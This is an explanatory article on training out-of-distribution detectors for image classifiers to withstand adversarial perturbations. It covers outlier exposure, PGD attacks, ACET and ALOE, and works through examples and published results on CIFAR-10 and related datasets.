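# Training out-of-distribution detectors on attacked outlier images

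## Why is it not enough to train a detector on ordinary outlier images?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a classifier is in use, inputs that belong to none of its classes. An image classifier built for ten kinds of object assigns one of its ten labels to any picture it receives, even a picture of something else, often with high confidence. A detector is meant to catch such pictures so that a person or a more cautious fallback system can deal with them.

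Inputs from the same distribution as the labelled training data are called in-distribution. A test input that belongs to none of the classes is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Some methods also train the network on examples from outside its classes, called outliers. By 2018, this kind of training had made detectors very good at rejecting unfamiliar images that nobody had tampered with. But other research had shown that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can change a network's output. Such changes can make a detector that is almost perfect on untouched images fail on almost all of them, even when each pixel is altered too little for a viewer to notice.

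### Confidence as a detector

A classification network with K classes produces K numbers for each input, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the confidence is 67%. If the first logit rises from 2 to 5, the confidence rises to 98%. Because of the exponential, modest changes in the logits make large changes in the probabilities, so high confidence is easy to reach. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

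Although confidence is misleading on its own, Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that it tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and a detector needs only that difference. Their maximum-softmax detector accepts an input if the confidence exceeds a threshold and rejects it otherwise. It needs no extra training and remains the standard baseline.

Papers on such detectors often report two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD input. Suppose four in-distribution images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images have 0.92, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The in-distribution image has the higher confidence in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 81%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to score OOD inputs as more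 in-distribution than in-distribution ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 95% for a network trained on small photographs of objects and tested against photographs of scenes, even though its average confidence on the scenes was 72%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. The FPR at 95% TPR (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. For example, suppose 19 of 20 in-distribution images have a confidence above 0.62, so the threshold is set there. If 10 of 50 OOD images also exceed it, the FPR is 20%. Lower is better, and accepting 95% of all inputs at random would give an FPR of 95%.

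### Outlier exposure

An ordinary classifier's training never penalises it for being confident about unfamiliar images, because it contains none. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added some. Their loss for a classifier has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

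The first term is the usual one, which is lower when the network gives the correct label y a higher probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier, and it is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. With ten classes, its minimum is log 10, about 2.30. It rises to about 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

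The outliers came from a large and varied collection of web images, separate from the OOD images used for testing. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum-softmax detector from 89.3% to 97.8%. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. The classifier hardly suffered: its error on CIFAR-10 went from 5.16% to 5.27%. (The paper's false positive rates need care. It treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its figures count false alarms on in-distribution images, the reverse of the definition above. AUROC comes out the same either way.)

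Training on outliers also helped the network detect kinds of images that were not among those outliers. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs got better at rejecting emojis. But using in-distribution images distorted with noise as outliers did not improve detection of new OOD inputs, because the network memorised the noise pattern. There was also almost no gain when the OOD test images closely resembled the in-distribution training data. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD test for a CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%.

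*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) confirms that outlier exposure improves detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but reports that it also lowers accuracy by over 10% under covariate shift, where inputs belong to a known class but look different from the training images. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions over a large region of possible images can also make them for some images it ought to classify.

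Most experiments in this field draw on the same few datasets:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and they share no classes.
- MNIST consists of handwritten digits.
- SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers.
- GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.
- 80 Million Tiny Images is a collection of small pictures scraped from the web and the usual source of outliers; the CIFAR images are a labelled subset of it, so experimenters first remove them.
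- ImageNet is a large labelled photograph collection, and its common version has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes.
- Textures contains 5,640 pictures of textured surfaces.
- Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.
- LSUN has ten kinds of scene, and experimenters either crop its images or shrink them.
- iSUN is a set of 8,925 further scene photographs.

The last four, together with SVHN, usually serve as OOD test data for the CIFAR networks.

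### How an attack finds its input

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that has a large effect on the network's output. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of that change under a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

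A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. When these are scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 1/255 lets an attacker change each number by one brightness level out of 255. If all of them change by that much, the L2 length of the change is about 0.22. An L2 budget of 0.22 would allow the same change, but it would also let the attacker change only one number, by 55 levels. Robustness under one norm is therefore a different claim from robustness under the other.

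The standard method of search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where L is the loss that the attack wants to increase, θ stands for the network's weights, α is the step size and S is the set of allowed changes. For an L∞ budget the procedure runs as follows:

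1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each value by α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget, or the valid pixel range, back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

For example, a pixel value might be 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8, a step of 2 and a random start at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. All 3,072 values move at once in this way. This is a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights to compute its gradients.

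Adversarial training builds this search into learning. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the allowed version of each training image with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even on that version. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, replaces them with the attacked versions, and updates the weights as usual.

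A small value for the inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network on those inputs. But PGD returns only the worst point it found, which may not be the maximum, so a high robust score shows that a particular attack failed, and a better one may exist. Mądry and colleagues argue that the gap is small in practice. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. From this they conjecture that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence covers only one kind of attack, and they acknowledge that isolated worse points could still exist.

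### Raising confidence and lowering it

An attack on a detector is meant to change the decision to accept or reject an input, rather than the label a classifier gives it. The attack can raise the confidence on an OOD input so that the detector accepts it, or lower the confidence on an in-distribution input so that the detector rejects it.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the training method ALOE, illustrates two attacks on a detector with a car that reads traffic signs. One attack alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign. The other alters a picture of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car doesn't stop. Both attacks use PGD on the softmax output. For the mailbox, PGD reduces the entropy of the class probabilities, which concentrates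 them on few classes. For the stop sign, it pushes the probabilities towards uniform.

Chen and colleagues hold that a detector should accept an in-distribution image even if someone has altered it to fool the classifier, because a stop sign with invisible changes is still a stop sign. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise objects to earlier detectors that treat attacked images as OOD. This convention matters for reading results, since a detector that rejected every altered image would look safe against the mailbox attack but would wrongly reject every altered stop sign.

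### Outlier exposure under attack

Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers, and tested it on six OOD datasets. Without an attack, the detector accepted 4.47% of OOD inputs at 95% TPR and had an AUROC of 98.54%. They then attacked both the in-distribution and the OOD test images with ten steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 1/255, the single brightness level described above. Under this attack, the detector accepted 99.99% of OOD inputs at the same TPR, and its AUROC fell to 25.13%.

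After the attack, the detector ranked an in-distribution image above an OOD image only about one time in four. Reversing the ranking would not fix the detector, because the original order is still correct for unattacked images. Even at the best threshold, the average of the two error rates (rejecting in-distribution images and accepting OOD images) was 50%, the same as for a detector that accepts every image.

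Tiny changes to thousands of pixel values can add up to a large change in a network's output, which helps explain a collapse of this size. Suppose a network gives an outlier the output that outlier exposure trains for, 10% for each of ten classes. Suppose also that the gap between one logit and the other nine changes with each of the 3,072 pixel values at a slope of 0.5, positive or negative. (The slope is invented for illustration, and real networks are not this linear.) An attack that moves every value by 1/255 in whichever direction widens the gap will widen it by 3,072 × 0.5 / 255, or about 6. Since e⁶ is roughly 400, the network's confidence in that class rises from 10% to about 98%.

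The second term of the outlier exposure loss measures the network's output only at the outlier images, not at nearby points. A network can therefore have a low loss on every outlier, and on most similar images, even if its confidence rises steeply a tiny distance away. Ordinary test images rarely fall in these steep regions, but PGD searches for them.

The damage depends on the dataset. On GTSRB, the same attack lowered the AUROC of outlier exposure only from 99.92% to 96.09%, although the FPR rose from 0.02% to 25.85%. Doubling the budget to 2/255 raised the FPR to 96.79%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 87.73% to 2.94% at the smallest budget. Outlier exposure was not unusually fragile, since the AUROC of the plain maximum-softmax detector also fell, from 91.61% to 10.34% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between methods mean little, but a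 single run is unlikely to explain a fall of 73 points.

Comparing such figures across papers is misleading, even when the researchers are the same. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), by the same team as the ALOE paper, tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 again with the same six OOD datasets and the same type of network, but a different attack.

| Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues, ALOE paper | Chen and colleagues, ATOM paper |
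|---|---|---|
| Inputs attacked | In-distribution and OOD | OOD only |
| L∞ budget | 1/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps | 10 | 40 |
| FPR at 95% TPR, clean → attacked | 4.47% → 99.99% | 3.66% → 99.94% |
| AUROC, clean → attacked | 98.54% → 25.13% | 98.82% → 0.34% |

Robust AUROC is 25% in one paper and 0.3% in the other, probably because the second test's budget is eight times larger rather than because one network was sturdier. The larger budget outweighs the effect of attacking only one side. The two papers' attacks on OOD inputs also maximise different quantities. The FPR columns don't show these differences because both are already at their maximum. A robust score can be interpreted only alongside the inputs attacked, the norm, the budget and the strength of the search. A method that scores well when only OOD inputs are attacked may never have been tested on the stop-sign case.

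Newer detectors are still vulnerable to attack. *RODEO* (2025) tested EXOE, a recent method using the pretrained image-and-text network CLIP, on the related task of novelty detection, and its score fell from 86.5% on clean inputs to 0.3% under attack. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, still describe leading detectors as highly susceptible. They add that some methods that perturb the input at test time resist attacks in only one direction.

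Standard adversarial training of the classifier covers only the labelled images, not the neighbourhood of the outliers. *HALO* (2025) therefore argues that a robust classifier does not automatically give a robust detector. The more direct remedy is to move the inner maximisation into the outlier term of the loss, which means attacking each outlier during training and penalising the network for its confidence on the attacked image.

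## How does training on attacked noise images lower confidence?

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proposed an early method that attacks outliers during training. The method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), uses images of random noise as outliers. It grew out of a theorem about ReLU networks, which include most image classifiers of that period. According to the theorem, scaling up almost any input far enough makes such a network arbitrarily confident about it.

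### Why ReLU networks are confident far from their data

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from linear layers and ReLU units splits the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Crossing from one region to another switches at least one unit on or off. Within a region no unit switches, so the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where each region has its own matrix V and vector a. Convolutions, skip connections and max or average pooling preserve this structure.

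The theorem multiplies an input x by a growing factor s. It assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, which means that no two classes respond to changes in the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Then, for almost any x,

$$\lim_{s\to\infty}\;\max_k\, p_k(sx) = 1$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The points sx form a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
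2. In that last region, the logit of class k is s⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. One class, k*, has the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩, so its logit eventually exceeds all the others. Two classes can tie only for a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost any".
3. The confidence in class k* can be written as

$$p_{k^*}(sx) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{\,s\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

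Each ⟨vₗ − vₖ*, x⟩ is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as s grows, and the confidence approaches 1.

A three-class classifier of two-pixel images shows the effect. Suppose its logits are W(x − 0.5), where the rows of W are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4). An image with one white and one black pixel, (1, 0), has logits of 2, −2 and 0, which give a confidence of 87%. Doubling the input to (2, 0) changes the logits to 6, −2 and −4 and raises the confidence to 99.96%. The all-white image (1, 1) is one of the exceptions, because the first two classes tie at every scale and so neither can exceed 50%.

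Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident predictions, doesn't stop the confidence from approaching 100%; it only happens at a larger s. Hein and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the classifier's outputs can recognise these inputs as unfamiliar. They also prove that a radial basis function network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training data. Its logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples, so they are all close to zero there. The softmax function alone therefore doesn't cause the overconfidence.

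The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so (2, 0) is not an image. A ReLU network could in principle have low confidence on every valid image outside its classes without contradicting the theorem. ACET tries to train for low confidence within that range.

### From noise to attacked noise

Hein and colleagues first describe a simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), which trains on noise images without attacking them. Its loss is

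$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_k\,\log p_k(z)\Big]$$

where z is a noise image drawn from the distribution p_out. The second term is the logarithm of the network's confidence on the noise. With ten classes it ranges from −2.30, when all classes are equally likely, to 0, when the network is certain.

CEDA closely resembles outlier exposure, which another group developed at about the same time. Outlier exposure uses photographs instead of noise, and its loss has no upper limit. Hein and colleagues preferred noise because using it requires no assumption about which unfamiliar images the network will receive. A noise image also almost certainly doesn't contain a real member of a class.

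Like outlier exposure, CEDA may leave confidence high close to its training points, and covering the whole noise distribution this way could take too many samples. ACET therefore replaces the confidence at z with the highest confidence in a neighbourhood of z:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

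This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, applied to the outliers only. The labelled images enter the first term unattacked.

To make the noise, Hein and colleagues shuffled the pixels of training images for half of the samples and drew uniformly random pixel values for the other half. They blurred both kinds so that neighbouring pixels would be similar, as they are in photographs, and then stretched the contrast back to the full range. One training step works as follows:

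1. Take a batch in which half the images are labelled and half are noise.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD on each noise image to raise the network's confidence, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.0075.
3. Keep the version of each noise image with the highest loss.
4. Update the weights to classify the labelled images correctly and to lower the confidence on the attacked noise.

Forty steps of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, so a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step just reaches the edge of the budget. A budget of 0.3 is about 76 brightness levels out of 255, whereas a change of one level was enough to defeat outlier exposure. A change of 76 levels would badly damage a photograph, but noise is still noise afterwards, and the attacked images in the paper show no trace of the training classes. Training with this large budget therefore rarely forces the network to lower its confidence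 on images it should recognise.

### A worked example with two pixels

The two-pixel classifier shows what the inner maximum adds. If the outlier is the mid-grey image (0.5, 0.5), its logits are all zero for any W, so each class gets a probability of 1/3, the lowest possible confidence. CEDA's second term is therefore already at its minimum and does not change the network during training.

ACET searches the square of images within 0.3 of mid-grey for the highest confidence. It finds this at the darkest corner, (0.2, 0.2), where the logits are −1.2, −1.2 and 2.4 and the confidence is 94.8%. CEDA cannot detect this change, which raises the outlier's confidence from the lowest possible value to above the 87% for the black-and-white image (1, 0).

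Shrinking W lowers the worst-case confidence. Dividing it by four reduces the confidence at the dark corner from 94.8% to 55%, but it also reduces the confidence on (1, 0) from 87% to 51%. If (1, 0) is a labelled training image, the classifier now has much lower confidence on an image it should recognise, and its confidence on the attacked outlier is still higher. Both fall together because a linear classifier's logits change at the same rate everywhere, so they can't be flat around the outlier and steep near the labelled image.

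A network with a hidden layer can. Let d be the difference between a pixel value and 0.5, and let the hidden layer compute

$$r(d) = \max(0,\,d-0.3)\;-\;\max(0,\,-d-0.3)$$

which takes two ReLU units per pixel. The result is zero whenever d is between −0.3 and 0.3. Now multiply these results by a matrix with rows (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−10, −10). Everywhere in the attacked square the logits are zero and the confidence stays at 1/3. For the image (1, 0), the hidden layer gives 0.2 and −0.2, the logits are 2, −2 and 0, and the confidence is 87%, exactly as before. The network avoids the linear classifier's loss of confidence, although its logits now change two and a half times as fast around (1, 0), so small changes to that image have a larger effect.

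*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports similar flat areas in trained networks. Its method, GOOD, penalises a calculated upper bound on the confidence around each outlier instead of the confidence reached by an attack. For the networks trained on handwritten digits, most OOD inputs lay in regions where the output was completely flat. This shows that training can produce such regions, but it is not direct evidence that ACET does.

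Flat regions also make robustness harder to measure. Where the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, even if an allowed change to the image would produce high confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a weak detector can therefore easily look robust, so they started some attacks very close to the original image and also tried attacks that had succeeded on other networks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

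Hein and colleagues compared ordinary training, CEDA and ACET on the same type of network, and the three had almost the same classification error. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against several kinds of OOD input. For attacked noise, they kept the attack budget used in training, 0.3, but ran 200 steps of PGD instead of 40. They did not attack the in-distribution images.

| OOD inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
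|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, clean | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise, attacked | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN, clean | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| LSUN classrooms, clean | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet without similar classes, clean | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

With CEDA, the network's average confidence was 10.0% on clean noise, the minimum for ten classes, but 98.5% on attacked noise. With ACET, the attack raised average confidence only to 11.2%. Networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. MNIST was an exception, where CEDA alone reached 99.8% on attacked noise, slightly above ACET's 99.2%.

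The 200-step attack was stronger than the one used in training, but it was still PGD, so it could have gotten stuck in flat regions. Consistent with this, the attack on a noise image on the CIFAR-100 network either reached 100% confidence or made no progress, and it rarely succeeded against ACET.

The benefit was uneven for photographs. Both noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks became much better at rejecting house numbers, but they were no better than the ordinary network at rejecting CIFAR-100 images. All three accepted more than 70% of those images at 95% TPR. The network trained on house numbers gained more, and ACET raised its AUROC against LSUN classrooms from 94.5% to 99.7%. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to lower when the OOD images have a structure similar to the training images. Photographs of unfamiliar animals share edges, textures and backgrounds with CIFAR-10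 images, and blurred noise has few of these features for a network to learn from.

ACET also lowered confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 test images, although it never trained on any. With an attack budget of 0.1, average confidence on these images was 63.3%, compared with 100% for the ordinary network. Hein and colleagues consider this an advantage because a detector could then reject some of the altered images. Under the stop-sign convention described earlier, a detector should accept altered in-distribution images, so the lower confidence would be a fault.

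### High confidence moves further away

The theorem also applies to ACET, because ACET trains the same kind of network. Even the hand-built network above has flat logits only inside its square, and they grow with distance beyond the edge. Hein and colleagues tested how far out high confidence begins. For each network, they took 10,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied each by a factor of at least 1, and searched for the smallest factor that raised the confidence to 99.9%. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, so they also clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and counted how many of the clipped images had a confidence above 95%.

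| Training data | Median factor, ordinary → ACET | Above 95% confidence after clipping, ordinary → ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 → 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% → 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 → 49.8 | 99.9% → 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 → 45.3 | 99.9% → 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 → 9.9 | 99.8% → 0.0% |

Scaling an input far enough always produced a confident prediction, as the theorem implies. ACET increased the median scaling factor required on three of the four datasets, by a factor of about 1.8 on SVHN and a far larger one on MNIST. The median did not change on CIFAR-100, an exception missing from the paper's general claim of a "significantly higher" factor.

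The clipped images matter more in practice because a camera could produce them. ACET removed nearly all of the overconfidence on three datasets but only half on SVHN. Scaling uniform noise by a factor of 50 and clipping it sets about 98% of the pixel values to their maximum, which makes the image almost entirely white. ACET's training noise always spans the full range of brightness and includes no images like this, which may be why the network is still overconfident on some of them.

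### ACET with photographs as outliers

The weak results on clean photographs could come from the method or from the noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained ACET with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers and report much better results than with smoothed noise. Replacing the log-confidence term with the cross-entropy loss of outlier exposure improved the results further. One likely reason is that the log-confidence term levels off near 100% confidence. Outliers that receive almost full confidence then produce hardly any gradient, although they need the largest correction.

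For CIFAR-10 they used a much smaller L∞ budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. At test time they attacked only the OOD images, using 500 steps of an improved PGD with five restarts, as well as attacks transferred from other networks. The table shows AUROC with and without these attacks.

| OOD inputs | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% → 13.0% | 92.4% → 11.0% | 90.7% → 74.5% |
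| SVHN | 87.7% → 10.6% | 97.6% → 3.7% | 96.6% → 88.0% |
| LSUN classrooms | 88.9% → 13.6% | 98.9% → 20.0% | 98.3% → 91.2% |
| Smoothed noise | 90.5% → 18.8% | 99.5% → 11.3% | 99.9% → 98.8% |

When trained with photographs as outliers, ACET detected clean CIFAR-100 images better than the ordinary network and kept most of that ability under attack. It also got better at detecting noise, which this version had not seen in training. ACET trained on noise had not beaten the ordinary network on clean CIFAR-100 images, and it had improved little on most photographs. On the SVHN network, however, the photograph-trained version's AUROC for smoothed noise was lower, at 83.5%, under an attack with a budget of 0.03.

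These scores come from attacks, and Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that even their stronger tests may overestimate robustness. They also calculated the AUROC they could guarantee against every attack within the budget, which for ACET was 0% on every dataset. Their bounds can be very loose for a network not trained to keep them tight, so 0% means they could not guarantee any robustness for ACET, even though a successful attack may not exist.

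Training on photographs also brought back some of the loss of confidence seen in the two-pixel example. The average confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images was 95.1% for the plain network, 85.1% with outlier exposure and 71.8% with ACET. When Hein and colleagues trained on noise, it had barely changed, from 94.9% to 94.8%. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after the CIFAR images are removed. Training then rewards high confidence on a labelled dog and low confidence on an unlabelled one. A flat region can't resolve that conflict, because the two images look alike.

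In the ATOM paper, Chen and colleagues ran ACET as a baseline for their own method, which selects the outliers it trains on. They used Tiny Images again, but with an attack budget of 8/255, about three times that of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Their training attack had only five steps, and they applied it to half of the outliers in each batch so that the network would also train on clean ones. Training took about 17 hours, compared with 5 for outlier exposure.

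On CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, this version of ACET had a clean AUROC of 97.67% and an attacked AUROC of 78.05%, compared with an attacked AUROC of almost zero for outlier exposure. The improvement looks smaller at a fixed threshold. At 95% TPR, ACET still accepted 74.45% of the attacked OOD images. It also accepted 12.28% of the clean OOD images, more than three times the share for outlier exposure. ACET's results varied widely between datasets, with an attacked AUROC of 90.57% on cropped LSUN scenes but 66.83% on Places365.

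A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five restarts, lowered the average only slightly, to 76.29%. It had a larger effect when the training data was CIFAR-100, reducing the AUROC from 59.45% to 48.77%, which is no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, the type of network and the choice of outliers mattered more than the strength of the attack. Changing the type of network raised ACET's attacked AUROC from 78.05% to 89.52%. With the original network and random crops from ImageNet as the outliers, it rose to 96.01%, and the share of attacked OOD images that ACET accepted fell from 74.45% to 17.10%. The same outliers raised the attacked AUROC of outlier exposure, which uses no attacks during training, to 43.88%. These figures again come from single runs. Chen and colleagues note that a random crop seldom contains a whole object from one of the CIFAR classes, so fewer outliers contradict the labelled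 data.

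## Why attack the ordinary training images as well as the outliers?

Standard adversarial training attacks only the labelled images and ACET attacks only the outliers, so each method leaves the other kind of image unprotected. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) measured how well attacks on unfamiliar images work when a model is trained to resist attacks only on labelled ones. They also made an early attempt to train on attacked versions of both. In 2020, ALOE and RATIO turned this idea into training objectives for confidence-based detectors.

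### Robust classifiers and unfamiliar images

Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They used a targeted attack, which picks a class (here at random) and searches for a change to the image that makes the network choose it. This attack always succeeded on an ordinary network. On the robust network, it succeeded for only 22.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, but for 44.9% of ImageNet photographs, 54.9% of images from VOC12 (another photograph collection) and 87.9% of Gaussian noise images. Handwritten digits were an exception, at 5.1%.

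Even a proof of robustness didn't extend to unfamiliar images. For an MNIST network trained to have a provable limit on its errors, the same kind of attack succeeded on 0.6% of digits but 72.1% of ImageNet photographs. The proof covers only small changes to digits, and adversarial training has the same limitation.

To close this gap, Sehwag and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 classifier an eleventh output, a background class for everything that belongs to none of the ten. Their loss is

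$$\alpha\,\tilde L(x_{\text{in}},\,y)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\,\tilde L(x_{\text{out}},\,y_b)$$

where y_b is the background class and α balances the two kinds of image. Each L̃ combines the loss on a clean image with the loss on its attacked version. The detector rejects any input that the network assigns to the background class.

Training with only 5,000 ImageNet photographs as outliers reduced the attack's success rate on other ImageNet photographs from 44.9% to 7.4%. With VOC12 images as the outliers, the rate fell to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over from one photograph collection to another. These rates understate how many attacked images get past the detector, because an attack counts as a success only if the network chooses the randomly picked target class. If the target is a truck and the network accepts the attacked photograph as a cat, the attack counts as a failure.

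### The ALOE objective

ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure) has no background class. Like outlier exposure, it trains for equal class probabilities on outliers, so that confidence can serve as the detection score. Chen and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

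The first term is ordinary adversarial training, which searches for the allowed change to each labelled image that makes the correct label least probable. The second term is the outlier exposure loss, with a search for the allowed change to each outlier that moves the class probabilities furthest from uniform. This term is similar to the later version of ACET that uses cross-entropy. The weight λ is 0.5, as in outlier exposure.

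A low loss in the first term protects against both wrong labels and low confidence. The search in that term looks for a wrong label, which the network may choose with high confidence, while an attacker who wants a car to ignore a stop sign needs low confidence. But if −log p_y stays below 0.105 for every allowed change, the correct label always has a probability of at least 90%, so the confidence is at least 90% too. Similarly, with ten classes, if the cross-entropy in the second term stays below 2.34, the confidence can't exceed about 20%. A threshold of 50% would then separate the two kinds of image under any attack within the budget. In practice, PGD may miss the worst change, and test images differ from training images, so a trained network has no such guarantee.

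The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of ACET shows what goes wrong without the first term. Its hand-built hidden layer keeps the logits at zero for every image within 0.3 of mid-grey, which protects the grey outlier from attack but not the labelled image (1, 0). An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 can move that image to (0.8, 0.2), where the logits reach zero and the confidence drops from 87% to 33%. The original linear classifier keeps at least 58% confidence on this image under the same attack, although it was overconfident on the attacked outlier.

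Suppose that training also attacks (1, 0), with a budget of 0.1. A hidden layer with four ReLU units per pixel can satisfy both terms:

$$r(d)=\big[\max(0,d-0.3)-\max(0,d-0.4)\big]-\big[\max(0,-d-0.3)-\max(0,-d-0.4)\big]$$

As d rises from 0.3 to 0.4, r(d) rises from 0 to 0.1, then stays at 0.1. The negative side mirrors this. Multiplying the result by a matrix with rows (20, 0), (0, 20) and (−20, −20) gives a confidence of 33% everywhere in the outlier's square and 87% everywhere in the labelled image's square, with all of the change in the gap between them.

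There must be a gap between the two squares, though. With a budget of 0.2 for the labelled image, they would touch at (0.8, 0.2), where the network would have to be both confident and unsure, which is impossible. Joint training therefore works best when the outliers are far enough from the labelled images for the chosen budgets.

### One training step

Chen and colleagues trained a type of convolutional network called DenseNet, again with Tiny Images as the outliers. At a budget of 1/255, one step of ALOE works as follows:

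1. Take 64 labelled images and 128 outliers, and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Run two steps of PGD on every image, with a step size of 1/255. For a labelled image, each step lowers the probability of the correct label. For an outlier, it raises the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution.
3. Compute both terms of the loss on the attacked images, multiply the outlier term by 0.5, and update the weights.

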